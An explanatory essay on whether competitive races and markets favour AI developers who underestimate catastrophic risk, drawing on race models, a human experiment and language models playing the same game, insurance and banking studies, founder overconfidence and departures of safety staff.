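*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models selection more directly. Some developers in its population always take precautions and others never do, and strategies spread when they earn more than others. The unsafe developers move *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they have a disaster and lose everything.

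Suppose the race is short and the final prize dwarfs any other income. Two safe developers who race each other earn half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize but finish sooner, so each earns *(1 − p)s/2* in the time a safe pair takes to finish. Everyone therefore earns more if all developers are safe than if all are unsafe when *p* is above *1 − 1/s*. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns *(1 − p)s* because it takes the whole prize, and the safe one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, it earns 1/4 on average by being safe and *3(1 − p)s/4* by being unsafe. Being safe therefore earns more only when *p* is above *1 − 1/(3s)*.

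If unsafe development is 50% faster, these two limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, unsafe development spreads even though developers would all be better off if they were all safe. It spreads despite a high chance of a disaster that falls on the developer that took the risk, because a safe developer earns nothing whenever it meets a faster one that survives.

This result depends on who competes with whom. In simulations where every developer had the same number of direct competitors, unsafe development was about as common as when everyone competed with everyone. It was much less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might influence all developers by focusing on the few well-connected ones.

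In models of this kind, strategies can spread because developers copy successful ones as well as because safe developers drop out, so only part of the process is strictly a selection effect. The model also leaves out beliefs, so it does not distinguish an unsafe developer who underestimates *p* from one who knows it exactly and accepts it. It assumes a population of two fixed types, and an experiment can test whether people fall into such types.

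### A race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the network model, ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing to develop a technology, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

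Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The prize for winning the race was much larger, at 100 points (worth £2), and the players split it if they tied.

Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who won after choosing Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum would have a 30% chance of a setback.

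Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble didn't significantly predict how often participants chose Unsafe.

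The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after participants' behavior differed from what their original model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, somewhat more often than people in the other groups. So participants responded to risk, but only weakly, and they did not respond to the difference between the two levels that the original plan compared.

The rules help explain why, because the best choice is to be slightly less safe than the opponent, and that depends more on the opponent than on the maximum risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once against that opponent is enough to win. If the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points. If the maximum is 60%, the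 player can expect 103. Choosing Unsafe in every round under the 90% maximum would earn only about 12 points.

In exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the opponent's last move was the clearest predictor of a participant's choice. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. People may have been retaliating or trying not to fall behind. Domingos and Han caution that they can't treat these associations as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

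The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored the players' first moves. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. That could be a selection effect, since players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often.

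Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners' rate of Unsafe choices was 16 percentage points higher than losers'. The rules guarantee such a gap, so it is not direct evidence that competition selects for recklessness. Each Unsafe choice gives a player an extra half-step, and the players otherwise take the same number of steps, so the one who chooses Unsafe more often always wins. The game is an example of the fully decisive race, in which the larger spender on performance wins every time.

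The race rewarded unsafe conduct as strongly as any race could, so if bold people had chosen Unsafe more often, they would have been overrepresented among the winners. Pham and colleagues found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble people picked and how often they chose Unsafe, which is practically zero. So although the winners behaved less safely than the losers, they were probably no bolder to begin with.

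There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. One choice among six gambles for small sums is only a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk, so it could miss a real relationship. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, which suggests that they differed from the others in some lasting way, perhaps in how competitive they were or what they expected of their opponents.

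The experiment can't test selection on mistaken beliefs, because it gave players almost no chance to misjudge the risk. The instructions gave the maximum risk and the formula, and the screen showed players their own current risk in every round. People also had to pass a comprehension test to take part, and the 27 who failed it five times didn't play. All the players therefore had the information that the five developers in the first section's example lacked.

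### The same race between language models

Pham and colleagues then gave the game to seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. The human average was 56%, but individual people's rates covered almost the whole scale, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range.

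The models' choices also depended on the attitude to risk that the researchers assigned them. Some prompts described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes, adapted from the gambles in the human experiment. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A boldly prompted copy would probably have a large advantage over a cautiously prompted one in a race with these rules. Competition can select for an attitude only if the attitude governs behavior, as it did for the prompted models but apparently not for the people. However, the models were following instructions, so this isn't evidence that they have risk preferences of their own.

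In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no assigned attitude chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). Under the two boldest attitude descriptions, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and last-place players 50%. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that the copies that had already chosen Unsafe most often had become the leaders than that leading made them choose it more. They haven't separated the two explanations, which would require comparing players with similar past choices or assigning positions at random.

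It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each move, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%, although the rules hadn't changed. The larger models may well do better, but a model's choices could still reflect the wording of the prompt as much as any judgment about risk.

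Like the human participants, the language models knew the maximum risk. A test of selection on mistaken beliefs would have to give each player a different, imperfect estimate of it, as Kagel and Levin did with the value of the prize in their auctions. Researchers could then see whether players whose estimates were too low won disproportionately often, and whether players learned to correct for this when they saw the true risk after each race.

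## Whether markets remove firms that underestimate risk

Some overbidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions ran out of money and had to stop, and the bidding may have improved partly because they were gone. Many economists have expected real markets to work the same way. If they do, a developer that underestimates risk might lead for a while, but its losses would eventually put it out of business.

The classic version of this argument is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. Alchian answered that they don't need to know. He compared the economy to natural selection, in which the firms that survive are those whose managers came close to maximizing profits "by luck or by design", as Econlib puts it. Friedman (1953) defended the same assumption by arguing that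 economists should look at what businessmen do in the market rather than what they say about it. He compared questioning them about their decisions to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

On Alchian's account, a firm's survival shows only that its conduct has suited conditions so far. If a precaution is unnecessary, a firm that skips it out of ignorance does just as well as one that skips it knowing this. A firm that skips a necessary precaution also does just as well until an accident happens.

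### When accurate beliefs win

Economists later asked whether markets also favor people with accurate beliefs. Suppose a town floods in 10% of years, and two investors divide all their money each year between an asset that pays only if there is a flood and one that pays only if there isn't. The share each investor puts on a flood equals the chance they think it has, which is the best rule for somebody who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. The realist puts 10% on a flood, and the optimist puts 2%.

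In a dry year, the optimist's wealth grows by about 9% relative to the realist's, because the optimist bet 98% of their wealth on a dry year and the realist bet only 90%. In a flood year, the optimist's wealth falls by 80% relative to the realist's. If the two start out equal, a decade without a flood, which has a 35% chance of happening, leaves the optimist 2.3 times as rich as the realist. But one flood after that leaves the optimist with less than half of the realist's wealth. In the long run, the optimist's wealth shrinks relative to the realist's by about 8% a year.

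The optimist is in effect selling flood insurance too cheaply, and the realist is buying it. The market corrects the optimist's error through this trade, which requires a buyer who collects after a flood.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, people who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth will eventually own everything. But if nobody follows that rule, the people with the most accurate predictions may not end up richest. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) lets people choose how much to save, and finds that accurate predictors then drive the others out, provided that everyone is equally patient.

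Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that this depends on markets being complete, which means that people can trade on every possible outcome. In complete markets, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. All else equal, the market favors people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and who did not rule out the truth at the start. In incomplete markets, other traits can matter as well, and people with accurate beliefs may lose. (Blume and Easley also point out that this kind of argument is an old one from the Chicago School of economics, and that people often wrongly credit it to Friedman.)

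This result holds only if all else is equal, including how much each investor spends. If the realist in the example spends 15% of their wealth each year and the optimist spends 5%, the optimist gets richer relative to the realist in the long run despite the floods. A company that reinvests nearly everything could likewise outgrow a better-informed rival that reinvests less.

### When mistaken beliefs win

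Misjudging risk can even help investors accumulate wealth. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders, investors who act on false beliefs, in this case about how much returns vary. They take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do, but they can still earn higher expected returns than rational investors who dislike risk about as much. The chance that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth can be close to one.

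A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose stocks return six percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an investor keeps a fraction *f* of their wealth in stocks, that wealth will grow faster than the safe asset by about *6f − 2f²* points a year in the long run. (The second term is the growth lost to volatility, since a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to repair.) A realist who dislikes risk might keep half in stocks and gain 2.5 points. An investor who dislikes risk just as much but thinks the variance is half its true size would put everything in stocks and gain 4 points.

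The error helps because the realist holds less stock than would maximize growth, and underestimating the variance leads an investor to hold more. A somewhat larger error would help more. An investor who thought the variance was a third of its true size would gain 4.5 points, the most possible. But one who thought it was a sixth of its true size would borrow to hold three times their wealth in stocks, and their wealth would grow no faster than the safe asset. De Long and colleagues' result also holds only if the noise traders don't affect prices. If enough of them bought stocks, prices would rise and the extra return would shrink.

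AI developers may resemble these investors more than Sandroni's. A developer that takes precautions to protect the public gives up some of its own growth, so a rival that underestimates the danger is closer to the policy that maximizes growth. If the precautions mostly protect other people, the developer will not regain that growth even if the danger turns out to be real.

Overconfidence can also raise a firm's profit by leading rivals to scale back. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, model two traders with private information and compare overconfidence to a commitment device. The comparison is easiest to follow with two manufacturers who each choose how much to produce. Each unit earns a margin of 12 minus their combined output. If both are realistic, each produces 4 units and earns 16.

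Now suppose one manufacturer believes its margin is 3 higher than it really is, and the other knows this. The overconfident manufacturer produces 6 units and earns 18, while the realistic one cuts back to 3 units and earns 9. If both are overconfident, each produces 5 units and earns 10. So each company earns more with an overconfident manager, whichever kind its rival has, but both would earn more with two realistic managers than with two overconfident ones. Kyle and Wang find the same prisoner's dilemma between investment funds for some parameter values in their model, and both funds then hire overconfident managers.

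The overconfident manufacturer benefits only if its rival cuts production. If the realistic manufacturer doesn't notice the overconfidence, it goes on producing 4 units. The overconfident one then produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by being realistic. In many of the race models described earlier, rivals respond to a fast competitor by speeding up, so a developer in such a race would gain nothing from looking overconfident.

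### Insurers that charge too little

An insurer sets its price years before it knows what the claims will cost. If several insurers estimate the claims on the same policy, the one with the lowest estimate can quote the lowest price and win the business. This makes insurance one of the closest commercial parallels to AI development, where a developer may move first because it underestimates harm.

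Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, studied American general liability insurance, which covers businesses against lawsuits over things like defective products. Prices fell in the early 1980s and rose sharply in 1985 and 1986, after insurers discovered that claims on their old policies would cost far more than the insurers had reported. For product liability and similar types of coverage, the average claim took five years or more to pay.

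Harrington and Danzon considered two reasons why an insurer might charge too little. It might have underestimated its future claims, or it might have known the price was too low and taken the risk because someone else would bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Shareholders in a failed insurer lose only what they invested, and guaranty funds, which states require other insurers to finance, pay many of its claims. These funds did not charge risky insurers more, and the customers they protected had little reason to avoid an insurer that was likely to fail. If the insurer failed and the business it covered couldn't pay either, the injured person bore the loss.

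In the model, insurers with little to lose are the most tempted to underprice. An insurer with a good reputation and loyal customers would lose both if it failed, so it charges more and holds more capital. But it will also cut its prices temporarily to avoid losing customers to a cheaper rival. A few underpriced insurers can therefore lower prices across the market, and this incentive effect adds to any selection taking place.

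Both explanations predict that insurers that charge too little will grow faster and later have to raise their claims estimates by more. To tell the explanations apart, Harrington and Danzon looked at which kinds of company did both. They used data on more than 200 insurers for each year from 1980 to 1982, and measured how much each insurer had revised its estimate of a year's claims five years later.

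To test for moral hazard, Harrington and Danzon looked mainly at reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another company to take on some of its liabilities. Regulators mostly watched the liabilities an insurer kept, so reinsurance could hide rapid growth. Insurers that relied on it more made larger upward revisions and also grew faster, even after subtracting the business they had passed on. If insurers were honestly reinsuring their riskiest policies, that would explain the larger revisions but not the faster growth. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, had smaller revisions and slower growth than companies with shareholders. Harrington and Danzon also expected this, since managers of mutuals have less reason to gamble. Heavy debt and large holdings of stocks, two other possible signs of risk-taking, generally showed no clear relationship.

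Harrington and Danzon tested for misjudgment by looking at inexperienced insurers. New entrants grew faster in some years, but their revisions were if anything smaller than other insurers'. Companies that did relatively little liability business also did not show the expected combination of fast growth and significantly larger revisions. Harrington and Danzon concluded that moral hazard had led some insurers to underprice, and found little evidence that misjudgment explained the differences between companies.

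This is evidence against a simple version of the selection effect, in which naive newcomers win the market by mistake. It is weaker evidence about misjudgment in general. The data included only 16 new entrants in 1980 and 25 in 1982, and their share of premiums never exceeded 4%. A test of inexperience also would not detect an experienced insurer with an unusually low estimate. When other insurers match a price cut, the differences between companies shrink, making either effect harder to detect.

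Misjudgment was common across the industry, or at least the reported figures were much too low. Insurers later raised them by an average of 19% for 1980, 29% for 1981 and 39% for 1982. Harrington and Danzon attribute much of this to a shift in claims that surprised everybody. An error that every insurer shares can't determine which of them wins business, but it can ruin several at once.

They also found that insurers with larger revisions grew faster in all three years, as either explanation predicts. But without two to four unusual companies in each year, the relationship was clearly significant only in 1982.

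Harrington also worked on a later study of a different line of insurance, *Crises in medical malpractice insurance* (2008), which leaves the question more open. It describes the earlier evidence of excessive price-cutting as consistent with either the winner's curse or weak incentives to stay solvent.

The market eventually corrects insurers that keep charging too little, because they must raise their prices or fail. But this takes years, and when an insurer fails, its competitors pay part of its unpaid claims through guaranty funds.

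### Lenders that accept the borrowers others refused

Banks have a related problem with loan applicants. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that each run an independent, imperfect test on every applicant. With more banks, more applicants pass at least one test, so the average quality of borrowers falls. A bad borrower whom several careful banks have refused can keep applying until one approves him by mistake.

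Suppose half of all applicants are good risks, and each bank's test is right 90% of the time. A single bank accepts 45 of every 50 good applicants and 5 of every 50 bad ones, so 10% of its borrowers are bad. If rejected applicants can try a second bank that doesn't know about the first refusal, 16% of all borrowers are bad. The share rises to 29% with five banks and 47% with twenty, even though each bank's test is as accurate as before.

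In *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, Shaffer (1997) shows that if twenty banks all relied on the same test, an applicant refused by one would be refused by all. That test would need to be right only 53% of the time to produce the same loss rate as twenty independent tests that are each right 90% of the time. But such a test would also turn away nearly half of the good borrowers, so the banks would not necessarily prefer it. In Shaffer's model, more competition always raises the loss rate, but it can also raise total profits if there are enough good borrowers.

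The model also predicts that new banks will do badly, because everyone the existing banks have refused will apply to them. Shaffer tested this on about 475,000 quarterly reports from American commercial banks between 1986 and 1995, comparing their rates of net charge-offs (loans a bank has given up on, minus whatever it later recovers). The rate was 60% below average in a bank's first year and not clearly different from average in its second. In years three to six, it was about double that of mature banks. It was still clearly higher in the seventh year, but the gap was no longer statistically significant by the tenth.

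Shaffer argues that inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because regulators require a new bank to have experienced people in key positions. A short record can be misleading because loans usually take time to go bad. The banks that were about to have the worst losses looked safest in their first year.

Shaffer also compared nearly 3,000 mature banks in more than 300 American metropolitan areas in 1990. Banks with more local competitors had higher losses. The average charge-off rate was about 1%. Going from five banks to six raised it by about 0.027 percentage points, and going from nine to ten raised it by 0.016. Each added bank therefore had a small effect, and the statistical model explained less than 2% of the variation between banks. But areas had between 4 and 311 banks, so the total effect could be substantial.

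The pattern held for commercial loans but not for consumer loans. That fits the theory, since banks were already using the same credit bureaus to check consumers. But there was no clear pattern for real estate and farm loans either, which Shaffer thinks may have to do with collateral or standard lending criteria. He also concedes that banks with many competitors might lose more because they lower their standards, which would be an incentive effect, rather than because they lend to applicants other banks refused.

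In Shaffer's account, a bank can attract the wrong borrower through an ordinary error, even if it isn't optimistic. In *The Winner's Curse*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht (2015) combine auction theory with banking theory to argue that overoptimistic banks lend too much and later write off unusually many loans. They tested the argument on German banks and suggest that their measure of excessive loan growth could help supervisors identify overoptimistic banks.

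### Why five quiet years prove little

Bad loans and underpriced insurance policies lead to losses within a few years, and a bank has thousands of loans to learn from. An AI developer that underestimates the chance of a single ruinous accident may go much longer without any sign of its mistake.

Imagine two firms that start out the same size. The cautious firm takes every precaution, grows 30% a year and has no chance of ruin. The risky firm skips some precautions because it believes they are unnecessary. It grows 50% a year but has a 5% chance of ruin each year.

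After five years, the cautious firm is 3.7 times its original size. The risky firm has a 77% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, it is 7.6 times its original size and about twice as large as its rival. So the firm that misjudged the risk will most likely be well ahead and have a perfect safety record.

Surviving five years is weak evidence that a firm is safe. Suppose an investor starts out thinking it equally likely that the firm has no chance of ruin and that it has a 5% chance each year. A safe firm would certainly survive five years, and a dangerous one would survive 77% of the time, so after five years the investor should still think there is a 44% chance that the firm is dangerous. That chance would fall below 5% only after the firm had survived 58 years. Even a firm with a 45% chance of ruin each year would survive five years about one time in twenty.

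An industry's record can be more informative than a single firm's. Among 100 risky firms, about 23 would fail within five years, and counting those failures would teach observers a good deal about the danger. But with only five such firms, there would be a 28% chance that none failed in that time.

Looking only at the largest firms can also hide the risk. If the industry began with 100 risky and 100 cautious firms, then after five years the 77 or so largest would all be risky, and none would have had a disaster. Asking them how they had stayed safe would be like asking octogenarians why they have lived so long, Friedman's example of a poor way to test theories of longevity.

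In the long run, the market removes each risky firm. A risky firm will probably have failed by its fourteenth year, and its chance of surviving falls toward zero after that. But risky firms can meanwhile gain market share as a group. The 100 that started with half the market would have, on average, 61% of it after five years and 86% after twenty, although about 64 of them would have failed by then. The survivors' extra growth more than makes up for the failures. In this example, the group would lose market share only if each firm's yearly chance of ruin were above 13%. An owner who knew the odds exactly and wanted to maximize expected value would therefore still choose the risky strategy.

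In practice, growth slows as firms run out of new customers, which would eventually help the cautious firms catch up. The danger can also change. American bank failures averaged only 2 a year in the 1970s and then about 130 a year from 1982 to 1991, according to Boyd and Gertler's *The Role of Large Banks in the Recent U.S. Banking Crisis*. The paper attributes the crisis to new competition and a series of shocks to the banks' loans, so the banks of the 1970s may not have been as fragile as those that failed later. But the low failure rate of the 1970s did not show how the industry would do under worse conditions.

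### When the cautious firm is ruined too

In the case described so far, the risky firm's accident ruins only that firm. The cautious firm survives and takes over the risky firm's customers, and its survival shows everyone else why the precautions mattered. In a second case, the accident destroys both firms.

| After five years | Only the risky firm is ruined | Both firms are ruined |
|---|---|---|
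| Chance that the risky firm survives | 77% | 77% |
| Chance that the cautious firm survives | 100% | 77% |
| Chance that only the cautious firm is left | 23% | 0% |
| Risky firm's relative size if both survive | 2 times as large | 2 times as large |

When only the risky firm is ruined, the cautious firm ends up ahead within five years in 23% of cases, and almost certainly does if the firms continue long enough. When ruin destroys both firms, the cautious firm never gets ahead, because it is smaller for as long as they both exist. After twenty years, there is a 64% chance that both are gone. If they survive, the risky firm is about 17 times as large.

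Markets do not correct firms' underestimates of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. They correct errors by moving money and customers from firms that were wrong to firms that were right, and after such a catastrophe nobody would be left to receive them or to learn from the mistake. Anyone able to check the historical record will find no such catastrophe in it, however large the risk has been.

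The same problem undermines the results showing that markets favor accurate beliefs. In the town that sometimes floods, the realist profits from the optimist's mistake by owning an asset that pays in a flood. If a flood would destroy the realist too, the asset is worthless to it. People can't usefully trade on an outcome that leaves nobody to pay or collect, so the market is incomplete where beliefs about catastrophe differ. The optimist then loses nothing to the realist by being wrong, and keeps whatever growth it gained by skipping precautions.

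Ordinary product faults are much more like private ruin. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files once in every 100,000 sessions and runs a million sessions a day, this will happen about ten times a day. Customers will soon notice and know which company to blame, and they can switch to a rival whose product still works. A developer that underestimates this kind of fault should lose customers quickly, as the classic argument predicts.

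Many AI accidents would fall between these cases. If a system helped criminals attack a hospital, the attack might lead to lawsuits against its developer and new rules that burden every developer. Cautious developers would then bear part of the harm, as careful insurers do through guaranty funds. They would still be there to benefit from their rival's losses, but they would benefit less the more of the harm they shared.

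Smaller accidents could help the market correct beliefs about larger ones if both have the same causes. A developer with careless testing might lose its customers over ordinary faults before it could build anything catastrophic. But this doesn't protect against a failure that appears only in more capable systems, or against a developer that tests carefully only for the faults its customers notice.

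## Who founds, leads and stays at AI companies

Before customers or accidents have any effect on an AI company, people have already decided whether to start it, who should lead it and whether to stay. These decisions can favor people with low estimates of risk, even if nobody intends it.

### Overconfidence and the decision to enter

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had groups of 12 to 16 students repeatedly decide whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there were five more entrants than winners, the entrants as a group made nothing.

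In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz. Significantly more students entered when skill mattered. They correctly predicted that too many people would enter those rounds, but entered anyway because each expected to be among the best. Even more entered in sessions where the students had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Camerer and Lovallo suggested that these students forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

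The founder of an AI company could reason similarly, believing without contradiction that AI companies are likely to cause a disaster and that their own will be among the careful ones. Such a founder would sound worried about the industry while overrating their own safeguards.

The experimental result is less secure than its fame suggests. Most of the original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran two experiments with men and women in every session and could not reproduce the main finding. In the first, which followed the original design closely, students who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often, the opposite of the original result. The women among them scored lower on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more often. In the second, which used an addition task, self-selection made no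 difference to entry.

Surveys of real founders also find great confidence. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviews this research. In one survey of 3,000 entrepreneurs, a third put their own odds of success at 10 out of 10 while giving similar businesses much lower odds. More than half of the American businesses founded in 1996 failed within six years. Among start-ups with venture capital, almost three-quarters left their founders with shares worth nothing, though a few huge successes raised the average to $5.8 million.

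Some founders also ignore bad news. A Canadian center that evaluated inventions advised many inventors to stop. About half of them kept spending time on their projects and almost a third kept spending money, but they gained little from it. The more optimistic inventors were more likely to persist. An AI developer that gets bad safety test results is in a similar position, except that the inventors mainly risked their own time and money.

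Other studies in the review don't support the view that founders are reckless or deluded. When researchers offered 700 heads of Chinese firms and 200 other people the same gambles for real money, the two groups made similar choices. The heads of firms were more willing to enter a contest of skill, but on average they didn't overestimate how well they would do, so they may have liked competing. In Sweden, entrepreneurs were more optimistic about the national economy than other people, and their forecasts were also more accurate.

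### Founders who value the work

People may also found companies because they like the work. Founders often say they value independence, and in experiments, people will pay for control. In one, students gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings so that their pay would depend on their own answer instead of a partner's. Åstebro and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for all the evidence on why people start businesses.

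Two later studies with much larger samples complicate this picture. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* uses American tax and social security records and finds that the self-employed earn significantly more on average than similar employees, so there is less need to explain their choice by a love of independence than the earlier surveys suggested. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026) follows 17 million American business applications. Applicants employed fewer people than they expected, mainly because many of the businesses never hired anybody. Those who expected to become employers and did so usually ended up with more staff than they had predicted. An investor who looked only at businesses that got going would therefore not see that applicants were too optimistic overall.

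A founder who loves the work can underweight risk without misjudging it. Builders enjoy making a powerful system, but much of the danger falls on people who don't share that enjoyment. If the people who enjoy the work most start the companies, the field will contain more people with a personal reason to accept danger on everyone's behalf. None of the studies of founders tests this, since they measure founders' own chances of success and not harm to others.

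### Higher stakes

*How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models a contest that people can decline to enter. Scientists choose between a safe project, which always produces an ordinary paper, and riskier projects, which fail more often but produce better papers when they succeed. An elite journal takes the best results and has room for a quarter of the scientists.

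If a paper in the elite journal is worth twice as much as an ordinary one, half the scientists in a large field try for it, and their projects succeed half the time. If it is worth three times as much, three-quarters try, and their projects succeed one time in three. If it is worth five times as much, everybody tries, and three out of four get nothing.

In the first two cases, researchers who try for the elite journal do no better on average than those who play safe. A 50% chance of a paper worth twice as much has the same expected value as a guaranteed ordinary paper. Higher stakes draw in more people, and the crowding pushes them into riskier projects until competing no longer offers an advantage.

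Incentives produce this effect, because the scientists in the model are alike and none of them misjudges the odds. But Gross and Bergstrom note that small personal differences, such as how much a scientist enjoys making a discovery, could determine who takes the bigger gamble. A slight difference in belief could do the same when competing and staying out are almost equally attractive. Gross and Bergstrom view the result fairly positively, because other pressures make scientists too cautious and a failed project mostly hurts the scientist who chose it. An AI company's gamble may also hurt other people.

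Higher rewards may also weaken the selection for founders who underweight risk. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of a disaster are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. When the rewards of founding an AI company are modest, only people with estimates below 5% might think it worth doing, and their estimates would average 2.5%. If the rewards grew until everyone below 15% joined, the average would rise to 7.5%, closer to the population's average of 10%. As AI companies become more valuable, newcomers may be more worried than the pioneers were, but also under more pressure to hurry.

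### Promotion by results

Boards and investors also choose who runs a company, often based on past results. Suppose ten managers compete for one promotion. Five are careful, and their projects always earn $10 million. The other five are bold, and their projects earn $20 million 40% of the time and lose $10 million the rest of the time, so they earn only $2 million on average.

If the board promotes the manager with the best result, it will choose a bold one unless all five bold projects fail, so it promotes a bold manager 92% of the time. With only one manager of each kind, the bold one would get the job 40% of the time. Having more candidates makes it more likely that at least one bold manager has been lucky, and the board never sees what the winner's method earns on average.

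In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor apply this reasoning to managers who underestimate uncertainty. Such managers take bigger gambles than they realize, and in the model they are more likely than realistic managers to become chief executive, even if the board cares only about the company's value. Some overconfidence can be good for shareholders, because a cautious chief executive may turn down risky investments that are worth making. Too much destroys value, and the board in the model fires chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid.

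Overconfident chief executives in the model also spend too little gathering information before they invest. For an AI developer, that could mean too little safety testing. A board that serves shareholders would have little reason to correct this if the harm fell mostly on outsiders.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a spectacular success can be evidence of poor judgment. Suppose 5% of new products become huge hits. A careful forecaster predicts success for 20% of the hits and 1% of the other products. A reckless forecaster predicts success for half of all products, chosen at random. The careful forecaster is right for about 95% of products and the reckless one for about half, but the reckless one is more likely to have predicted any particular hit. If there are equal numbers of each, 71% of the people who correctly predicted the latest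 hit will be reckless.

Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern among professional economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*. Those who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. Denrell and Chengwei Liu extended the argument in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). They showed that where people can reach the top through large gambles or early luck that builds on itself, the best performers may be less skilled than those just below them. Participants in their experiments still tended to assume that the top performers were the most skilled.

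Most of today's best-known AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, helped found the companies they became known for running, so boards did not promote them in this way. But investors also judge people on results when deciding whom to fund. Several of these leaders bet early that AI would progress quickly, when most experts disagreed, and they were right.

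Denrell and Fang's argument gives some reason to discount a single bold prediction that came true. It applies much less to someone who has been right repeatedly, because repeated success is less likely to be luck. But even a long record of predicting what AI can do is little evidence of good judgment about rare accidents. People who expected AI to become powerful quickly were also often among the first to think it dangerous, so success at prediction may have brought some unusually worried people into leadership.

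### When worried staff leave

Suppose a company has 100 employees. Half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 30 put it at 20% and 20 put it at 50%, which makes the average 18.5%. If ten of the most worried leave, the average falls to 15%. If the company then hires ten people who think the chance is 5%, the average falls to 14%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, resigned in May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In August Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that the number of staff working on the safety of such advanced systems had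 fallen from about 30 to about 16. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

Steven Adler, another safety researcher, had left in November 2024. In January 2025 he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and thought the race toward artificial general intelligence was a very risky gamble. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

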